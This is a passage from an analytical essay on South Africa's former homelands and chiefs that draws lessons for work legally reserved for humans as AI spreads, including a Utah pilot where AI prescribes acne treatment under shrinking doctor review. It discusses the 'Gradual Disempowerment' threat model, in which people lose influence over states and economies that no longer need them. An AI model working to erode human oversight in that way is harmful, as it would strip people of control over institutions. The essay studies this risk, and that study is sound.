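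Two other findings on migration support her reading. In the 2011 census, people who had moved out of a former homeland since 2001 were as likely to have work as people who had moved between other parts of the country. Lochmann also cites a 2020 study by Justin Visagie and Ivan Turok, who found that about 385,000 people, or two-thirds of the rural-to-urban migrants who were poor in 2008, had escaped poverty by 2014. Some of them would probably have escaped it without moving, since poverty was falling in the villages too.

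Lochmann concludes that the gap comes mainly from where people live. Her evidence fits this, but migrants may be unusually capable or well connected, and the people they leave behind might not do as well if they moved. Carrillo and colleagues found that moving to a homeland as a child somewhat reduced people's schooling and earnings, so where someone grew up can still affect them after they leave.

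Migrants have done more for their households than for the places they came from. In 2014, 23 per cent of households in the former homelands received money from relatives elsewhere, compared with 9 per cent of other households. Households whose migrants had returned built up wealth faster. But returning migrants were no more likely than their neighbours to start a business, and the districts with the least diverse economies have many grandparents and children and relatively few adults of working age.

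Some municipalities in the former homelands did much better. Twenty-five had employment rates above 30 per cent in 2011, including Musina at 53 per cent and Rustenburg at 49 per cent. Lochmann found that employment was higher in municipalities where people spoke many different first languages, even after she allowed for mining, population density and distance to a city. In the least diverse parts of the former homelands, a person had about a 25 per cent chance of being employed, compared with 45 per cent in similarly uniform places elsewhere. In the most diverse places, the gap disappeared. The homelands had separated people by language, so that policy may have reduced employment, but it is at least as likely that jobs came first and attracted people from many areas.

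Employers stay away from the former homelands partly because settlements are spread out and badly connected, which makes moving workers and goods expensive. No single company would gain enough from the missing roads and pipes to pay for them, and local government is often too weak to provide them. In some areas a district municipality receives the national money for water, but a smaller municipality inside it supplies the water and often doesn't get the money. Special investment schemes have occasionally worked. The Maputo Corridor, which crossed three provinces and included some former homeland areas, attracted $6 billion of private investment and created 65,000 jobs between 1996 and 2001, but most others achieved far less.

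### Schools along KwaZulu's old border

Courtney compares schools within 10 kilometres of the former border between KwaZulu and the rest of Natal. Before 1994, KwaZulu's education department ran the schools on one side, and the Natal Education Department ran those on the other. He then subtracts the differences he finds across borders that never enclosed a homeland. He estimates that going to school in the former homeland reduced school completion by 10 per cent in 2021.

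Elevation and slope do not change at the border, and the former homelands on average have better rain and soils than their provinces as a whole, so the border did not simply follow bad land. However, topsoil is more degraded just inside the former homelands, which fits Moll's account of families wearing out the land because they had too little of it.

The gap in exam results between schools inside and outside the former homeland has lasted. Pupils who started school after 1994 scored about 10 points higher in their final exams than those who started under apartheid, but schools outside improved by about 1.5 points more than schools inside. That estimate comes from 1,585 schools very close to the border and has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it is too imprecise to show that the gap widened, but there is no sign that it closed.

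Courtney's comparison works only if the schools on either side of the old border serve similar children. Parents can send a child across it, and those who do may have more money or ambition. The Natal Education Department also ran the white schools, many of which now charge fees. If the comparison group includes many of these schools, part of the 10 per cent reflects the difference between white and Black schooling under apartheid, which also existed far from any homeland.

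Inequality in schooling is also older than the homelands. In 1881 the Cape government spent about £1.74 per pupil on public schools, whose pupils were mostly white, and £0.42 on mission schools, whose pupils were mostly Black. In *When Do Colonial Institutions Persist?*, Ferber, Brown and Fourie (2026) found that how far pupils progressed in a Cape school in 1905 predicts mathematics results in nearby schools in 2018, but they do not claim that one caused the other. Critics of this kind of research argue that many such links weaken once the statistics account for how alike neighbouring places are. Ferber and her colleagues treat a lasting gap as a result of policy, because it survives only while governments leave in place whatever passes it on.

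It is unclear why the gap persists between KwaZulu and the areas just across its border. Class sizes and teachers' pay differ across the border, but Courtney finds that these differences do not explain the gap. He points to parents who were poorly educated themselves, and to the survival of chiefs and communal land. His satellite data cast some doubt on the second explanation. Between 1993 and 2021, night-time lighting in KwaZulu caught up with the areas just across the border, while Ciskei and Venda fell further behind. Chiefs are especially strong in KwaZulu, so if chiefs and communal land generally held places back, it should have been one of the last to catch up. However, lighting may reflect electricity supply more than income.

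### How chiefs kept their place

The 1993 interim constitution recognised chiefs but gave them much less power than they asked for, because most of its drafters wanted equal rights for individuals and no representation by ethnic group. Inkatha then threatened to boycott the election. To win Inkatha over, the other parties agreed that a province's constitution could provide for a traditional monarch, and mentioned the Zulu king in particular.

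In its last days KwaZulu's assembly also put most of the homeland's land into a new body, the Ingonyama Trust, and made the king its sole trustee. Homeland assemblies had rarely decided anything so important about land. The trust now holds about 30 per cent of KwaZulu-Natal. Residents can hold and inherit plots under customary law, but they do not have private title. In 2021 the High Court in Pietermaritzburg ruled that the trust had acted unlawfully by getting residents to sign leases and pay rent for land they already held.

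The final constitution of 1996 recognised traditional leaders but left their powers mostly to ordinary laws. The first major one was the Traditional Leadership and Governance Framework Act of 2003, which let the tribal authorities created under the 1951 Act continue as "traditional councils". It required some of their members to be elected and a third to be women. Politicsweb's *Verwoerd's last laugh* notes that the Act secured some of the old tribal boundaries and allowed the areas under chiefs to be extended. The Communal Land Rights Act of 2004 would have given the councils a large role in administering land, but the Constitutional Court struck it down before it took effect.

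Critics called this series of measures the "Bantustan Bills". According to Pearson (2024), in *Reflections on the Role of Traditional Authorities in Land Governance*, the bills threatened the land rights of millions of rural people. A woman in a village could now vote in national and local elections, but she usually had no vote on who became chief, and the chief might still decide whether her son got a plot.

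### Votes in exchange for recognition

The ANC had fought the homelands, yet it strengthened the chiefs who had helped to run them. De Kadt and Larreguy (2014), in *Agents of the Regime?*, explain this as an exchange. A chief's position depends on the state, so he has reason to support a party that can protect it and reward him. In return, he brings in his people's votes. He cannot see how anyone votes, but he can tell people which party he favours or keep rival campaigners out, as some Transkei chiefs did in 1968.

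In a draft of a paper published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2018, de Kadt and Larreguy tested whether support for the governing party, the ANC, was higher where chiefs were aligned with it, and looked for signs that the chiefs were acting as brokers. They estimated that chiefs raised the ANC's vote share in the former homelands by 8.2 percentage points and its national share by 2.5 points. Together, these figures imply that the former homelands cast roughly three in ten of the country's votes. In the 400-member National Assembly, 2.5 points is about ten seats. Changing most of the constitution takes 267 votes, and the ANC won 266 seats in 1999, so ten seats could easily affect whether it can do so alone.

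The 8.2 points are hard to interpret because chiefs do not choose their allies at random, and a chief may join the party his people already prefer. The ANC government was also bringing grants and electricity to the same villages, which gave voters a reason to support it whatever their chief told them. The estimate is more convincing if support followed the chiefs' alignment and not just homeland boundaries. KwaZulu is important for checking this because many of its chiefs backed Inkatha.

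Other evidence supports the idea of an exchange, though it doesn't show how large the exchange was. *'One chief, one vote'*, based partly on a visit to the Northern Province during the November 1995 local elections, describes chiefs who had learned to combine appeals to tradition with the language of the liberation struggle. According to Politicsweb, the ANC came to see chiefs as able to deliver a rural block vote. *Collisions, collusions and coalescences*, by Buthelezi and Vale, recounts how Cyril Ramaphosa and his team paid well-publicised visits to the Zulu and Xhosa kings in January 2018, weeks after he narrowly won the ANC leadership.

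Chiefs may have more parties to bargain with now. The ANC lost its majority in 2024 and formed a coalition in which Inkatha's leader, Velenkosini Hlabisa, became the minister responsible for traditional leaders.

### An invalid law that is still in force

Parliament passed the Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act in 2019. According to SAnews' *National Assembly passes Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2019), its stated aims were to combine the existing laws on traditional leaders, correct shortcomings in those laws, and legally recognise Khoi-San communities, descendants of the region's earliest inhabitants, for the first time. Khoi-San leaders would also be able to join the official Houses of Traditional Leaders.

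Rural activists objected mainly to the Act's provisions on land and accountability. The International Land Coalition (2023) reports their view that the Act gave traditional authorities new powers over land and removed some of the few democratic rules in the earlier legislation. One section, for example, let councils make agreements with outside bodies, which could include mining companies.

Constance Mogale, a campaigner for rural democracy, and other applicants challenged the Act in the Constitutional Court in 2021 and won in May 2023. The court declared the Act invalid because Parliament had not properly involved the public in making it. It described the people affected as those with "the least access to power, wealth and influence". The ruling was about procedure, so it did not settle how much power chiefs should have. The court suspended its order for two years to give Parliament time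 to pass the law again.

Parliament missed the deadline, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa set out what had happened in a later judgment. For the first two months the minister was unsure of his department's role. A new bill was ready by late 2023, but the government left it off its list of priorities before the 2024 election. Then, just before officials planned to introduce the bill, they discovered that they had to publish it for comment first. The judges called the minister and his department "lax, misguided and inattentive" and thought there had been little political will.

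The court nevertheless extended the suspension to 29 May 2027. Even the people who had brought the original case "reluctantly" agreed, because if the Act lapsed, the appointments of many traditional leaders could become void and Khoi-San communities would lose their new recognition. The activists also wanted Parliament to report regularly on its progress, but the court refused, saying that such close supervision would interfere too much with Parliament's work.

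The Act therefore remained in force in late 2026. The Houses it created were still operating in June, when Deputy President Paul Mashatile greeted the deputy chairperson of the national House and the chairperson of Limpopo's House in a speech to traditional leaders in Limpopo (Mashatile 2026, *Engagement with Traditional Leaders*). The Speaker of the National Assembly had already told the court that Parliament was unlikely to finish work on the new bill by the end of 2026. Some royal families want the constitution itself changed. In November Mathole Motshekga, a senior figure in the Bolabedu kingdom, told Scrolla.Africa that the constitution should treat kings and queens separately from chiefs.

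### Do people want chiefs?

Supporters say chiefs offer poor people things they would struggle to get elsewhere. A family can get a plot without the money to buy one, and a nearby chief's court can settle a quarrel over cattle or a boundary in the local language and without lawyers. Chiefs also stay in office much longer than councillors, which may make them care more about a place's future. *Indigenous Institutions, Traditional Leaders and Elite Coalitions for Development* (Beall and Ngonyama, 2009) found that alliances between chiefs, politicians and business leaders had helped development in Durban, which includes a good deal of former KwaZulu land.

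Surveys across Africa find broad support for traditional leaders, often among people who also support elected government. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026) reviews this work and compares communities on either side of colonial borders. It traces part of today's variation in trust to how colonial governments ruled, so chiefs seem to have inherited some of their standing instead of earning it. These findings cover the continent and do not measure what people in the former homelands think of their own chiefs. People who need a chief's goodwill to get land may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

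The main argument against chiefs is that a bad one is hard to remove. *Traditional, Democratic, Accountable?* (2014) reports that more than 14 million rural South Africans live under traditional leaders, and describes leaders who block or undermine projects that residents organise themselves. In the nineteenth century, discontented followers could leave and found a new chiefdom. Residents today can move to the city, but they usually have to give up their land, and a free plot is worth most to those least likely to find a job in town.

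People could oppose the 2019 Act without opposing chieftaincy. Mashona Wetu Dlamini, one of the applicants who challenged it, sat on the traditional council of Amadiba, on the Pondoland coast. Many of the Mpondo who rose against their paramount chief in 1960 had also done so in the name of custom.

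## What the case suggests for human-run sectors protected from AI

By 2014 households in the former homelands lived more on state grants than on wages. Some AI researchers worry that people in general could come to depend on an economy that has little use for their work, and lose political influence as a result.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also influence them without trying. A government has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs willing soldiers. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people producing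 things for other people.

If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on human workers will fall behind those that don't. Wages and the taxes on them will shrink, and strikes will lose their force. A government funded by taxes on AI profits could more easily ignore its citizens, as oil states can, because it wouldn't need their taxes. Automated police and armies would remove the chance that officers or soldiers refuse an order. Elections could continue but matter less, and none of this would require an AI system to plot against anyone.

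One reply comes from *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents. It argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the profits. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in redistribution too, because people who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state and come to depend on it.

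*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of getting it back. By that standard, the homelands' weakness was not permanent, because their residents gained the vote in 1994.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions in some ways flourish more than ever, though the peoples themselves remain marginal in the countries around them. The comparisons with the homelands here are mine.

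### Proposals to keep work for people

A shielded human-run sector is an area of work or government that law or subsidy reserves for humans even though AI could do the work more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues discuss measures that would create one, including compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such measures to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Each gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that adopt the measures may also fall behind countries that do not. But the measures could allow time to develop something better.

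In August 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed setting aside a "Human Reserved" domain of work. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of his essay, he argues that some tasks should stay human on principle, such as telling a patient that a disease is incurable. He argues that other jobs need protection because the people in them, like a 55-year-old construction worker, cannot easily change careers. He would also tax robots and AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he thought an extreme version might initially cover 40 per cent of jobs. He left open who would choose the jobs and how governments would enforce the rules. Canadian HR Reporter's *'Human reserved'* noted that no government had adopted such a framework.

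The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in GeekWire that a rule reserving care work for people does not supply carers. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections show about 765,000 openings a year. If machines could not fill the gap, he argued, care would go to "the families who can outbid everyone else". He would tax labour and capital equally and use the money to retrain workers and top up low pay. Etzioni also objected to the token tax, because the price of a given level of AI performance fell 280-fold in two years. That is a good objection to a tax set as a percentage of the price, but a fixed charge per token would not shrink as prices fell.

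Narrower rules already exist. An Illinois law allows only licensed therapists to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts American laws and bills by how much they leave to the worker. The weakest require only some "human involvement", so a quick glance at the software's output may satisfy them. Others give workers the right to override the software or require them to gather their own evidence. The strictest prohibit AI from doing specific tasks, such as triage and care plans in an Illinois bill on nursing.

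A right to override software does little for workers if their employers punish them for exercising it. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure barred companies from setting performance targets that might push workers to accept an AI model's recommendations, but a later version dropped the ban. Khan also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a worker takes the blame when an automated system fails. Chiefs who enforced cattle culls in the 1950s were in much the same position.

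Workers who use AI are also hard to place inside or outside a protected human sector. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A protected profession that bans AI tools will become steadily more expensive relative to those teams. If it allows them, it may remain officially human while software makes more and more of the decisions.

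Some laws reserve offices, rather than jobs, for humans. Italy's 2025 AI law lets courts use AI for administration but leaves judges to interpret the law and assess the facts (Orrick, *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law*, 2025). A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would bar AI from serving as a company officer, director or manager. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, a step described as premature in an AI Frontiers article. These rules determine who may hold a title or a right. The homelands had African presidents and cabinets but remained powerless, which suggests that a human-run sector would need more than reserved offices.

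### Seven questions

The history of the homelands suggests seven questions to ask about any shielded sector.

- Who appoints its leaders, and can its members remove them? In Transkei, chiefs on the government's payroll outvoted most of the elected members when the assembly chose its first chief minister.
- Who can override its decisions? South Africa's Parliament could rewrite a self-governing territory's constitution whenever it liked.
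- Who pays, and what do they want in return? Botswana's first budgets relied on British aid, but Britain wanted the aid to end and had no use for a dependent Botswana.
- Who commands the police and army? Lucas Mangope had more revenue than other homeland leaders but could not count on his own soldiers.
- Do members keep a vote in the wider country? South Africa's present provinces also live on central money, but their residents help elect the Parliament that sets the amount.
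- Can members leave? The pass laws let employers hold down wages because men who refused mine work could not simply move to a city and take a factory job.
- Does the wider economy need them? Strikers in Durban won concessions that homeland cabinets could not, because factories could not quickly replace them.

### Two ways to protect the same work

Suppose a country allows only people to look after the old in care homes. Human care costs 100 a year, in some convenient unit, and robots could do it for 20. (The figures are invented.)

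In the first version, a Care Service runs the homes on a yearly grant of 100. A minister appoints its director and can change the list of reserved tasks by regulation. The staff elect a council, which decides rosters and training.

The government could save 80 a year by opening the work to robots, and 90 if the robots' cost fell to 10. The temptation to do so would therefore grow as robots got cheaper, even if the carers did nothing wrong. A government that wanted to avoid a public fight could freeze the grant instead. If wages rose by 5 per cent a year, the same grant would pay for only 61 per cent of the original staff after ten years. The staff council would still meet, but its main decisions would probably be about which homes to close.

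In the second version, a Care Trust does the same work with its own assets. Its members elect the board, and the government cannot change the list of reserved tasks without the board's consent. If the assets earn 4 per cent a year, the trust needs 2,500 to cover its costs, which equals 25 years of spending. Few governments would hand over that much up front, but a trust that had it could keep operating under a hostile finance minister.

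| Question | Care Service | Care Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | A minister | The members |
| Who can override it? | The minister, by regulation | Nobody, on reserved tasks, while the veto stands |
| Who pays? | The government, year by year | Its own assets |
| Who commands force? | The government | The government |
| Do members vote nationally? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they leave? | Yes, if there are jobs elsewhere | Yes, if there are jobs elsewhere |
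| Does the economy need them? | Only while the law keeps robots out | Only while the law keeps robots out |

The trust is much stronger on the first three questions but no better placed on the other four. Its income still depends on rules that other people make, as Bophuthatswana's casino income depended on South Africa's ban on casinos. A special tax on the trust's investments could do as much damage as a cut in a grant. Its veto works only if a court is willing to uphold it and the government is willing to obey the court. KaNgwane's leaders sued and got their assembly back, but only because Pretoria expected to lose and backed down.

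A veto also lets its holder block decisions but not make them. Mangosuthu Buthelezi could refuse independence for KwaZulu but could not make national policy. The trust's board could likewise keep robots out of care homes, but it would have no say over how the rest of the economy used them or what happened to the carers' families when other jobs disappeared.

Having its own money could also lead the trust's board to neglect its carers. Kulveit and colleagues think oil states neglect their citizens partly because they do not need their taxes, and a board living on investments would not need its carers' fees. It could neglect the old people in its homes even more easily, since they do not elect it. Elections for the board would therefore matter more than in a body that had to raise fees from its members. The veto would also protect a bad board from the government.

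### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Licensed professionals normally write first prescriptions. In October 2026 Utah began opening a small part of this work to AI, in a pilot with the company Nolla Health. Adults with mild or moderate acne send pictures of their face and answer health questions. The AI can then prescribe creams and other topical treatments from approved options, but it cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

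ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the doctors' part shrinks as cases accumulate:

| Stage | What the AI does | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Proposes a prescription | Approve each one before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Issues prescriptions itself | Review them afterwards, every day |
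| After that | Issues prescriptions itself | Review a sample every week |

If the doctors refused to take part in the first stage, no prescriptions would go out. If they refused in the third stage, the weekly checks would lapse, but the AI could go on prescribing unless Utah stopped the pilot. So doctors lose this bargaining power well before their role ends.

Doctors and patients have no veto over changes to the plan. The parties to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) are the state's AI office, its licensing division and the company. All three must sign any change, so the company cannot relax the reviews on its own. The company consulted the Utah Medical Board and outside physicians before the launch, but one of the doctors overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical adviser, which is a weak arrangement if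 the reviews are meant to be independent.

The agreement partly protects the doctors from becoming Elish's crumple zone, because the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Under the agreement, the waiver lasts twelve months and is not a state endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system might count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

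An AI can write prescriptions in Utah but cannot hold legal rights there, because Utah is one of the four states that have banned AI personhood. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions amounted to giving "something that is not human a medical license". According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as strict as those for doctors.

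Opening this task may well be good for patients. Many people cannot easily see a dermatologist, and acne cream is a sensible place to start. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If that holds, they would disagree with fewer than 20 of the 500 in the second stage, and some of those would be cases on which doctors disagree among themselves. But the pilot also shows that a government can open protected work gradually, through administrative steps, without ever holding a vote on whether the work should stay human. One small pilot does not show that Utah will open riskier prescribing in the same way.

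### How a shielded sector would differ from a homeland

The homelands grew out of the conquest of a Black majority, whom the government then denied the central vote and free movement. A rule that only people may work as nurses keeps machines out of a job but leaves the nurses free to vote, live where they like and resign. Separate treatment in law is not enough to make a protected nursing profession a homeland.

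South Africa's colour bar looks more like job protection than the homelands do in one respect. It shielded white miners, who could vote, from competitors who would have worked for much less. White miners earned many times as much as African miners, so protection from cheaper competition does not in itself make workers weak. However, the mines needed white miners as long as the law kept Africans out of skilled jobs and no machine could do the work. The colour bar was also unjust because it excluded other people, which a rule against machines does not do.

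The vote is probably the most important difference. If 40 per cent of jobs were reserved for people, those workers would be a powerful voting bloc, whereas workers in a sector with 1 per cent of jobs would need allies. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will keep their influence once governments no longer need the voters for anything else.

The former homelands after 1994 offer some evidence that votes can help people whose work the economy hardly uses. Few employers wanted the residents' labour, but the governing party wanted their votes, and they got grants and better services. Their votes did not bring many jobs or stop Parliament from strengthening the chiefs. This is only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the South African state still depended on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

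### Why the later homelands are the closer comparison

For much of the twentieth century, mines and farms needed workers from the reserves. People in a sector protected from AI would be in nearly the opposite position, because employers could replace them with AI as soon as the law allowed. Their position would be closer to that of the homelands in the late 1970s and 1980s. By then the homelands held many people no employer wanted to hire, so their leaders gained little by threatening to withdraw workers.

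Human carers could still go on strike, and the strike would be disruptive because nobody else would be allowed to do their work. But the government could end the strike, and save money, by allowing robots to provide care. The carers' bargaining power would come from the law that protected them, so it would not be much use in defending that law. They would have to rely on the vote, the courts and public sympathy instead.

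Even in the later homelands, many residents had some economic power because they belonged to unions in South African factories and mines, which could not run without them. People in a shielded sector might lack this advantage. If AI did most of the work outside the sector, they would have few relatives or allies in jobs that mattered to the government. They would probably have far better political rights than homeland residents did, but less economic power than a unionised migrant worker.

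A single case cannot show which of the seven questions matters most. In the homelands, conquest, racial law, outside money and outside control of the armies were all present at once, and even Bophuthatswana and Botswana differed in too many ways for a comparison to separate the effects of money from those of recognition. The questions also come from this case, whose outcome was already known, so it is no surprise that they fit it. Oil states, licensed professions and self-governing Indigenous territories would be useful further tests.

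Every government in this history also needed human officials and soldiers. Bantu Holomisa survived in Transkei, and Mangope fell in Bophuthatswana, largely because of what their soldiers and officials chose to do. The homelands therefore provide no evidence of how long a protected sector would last under a government whose officials and soldiers were machines.
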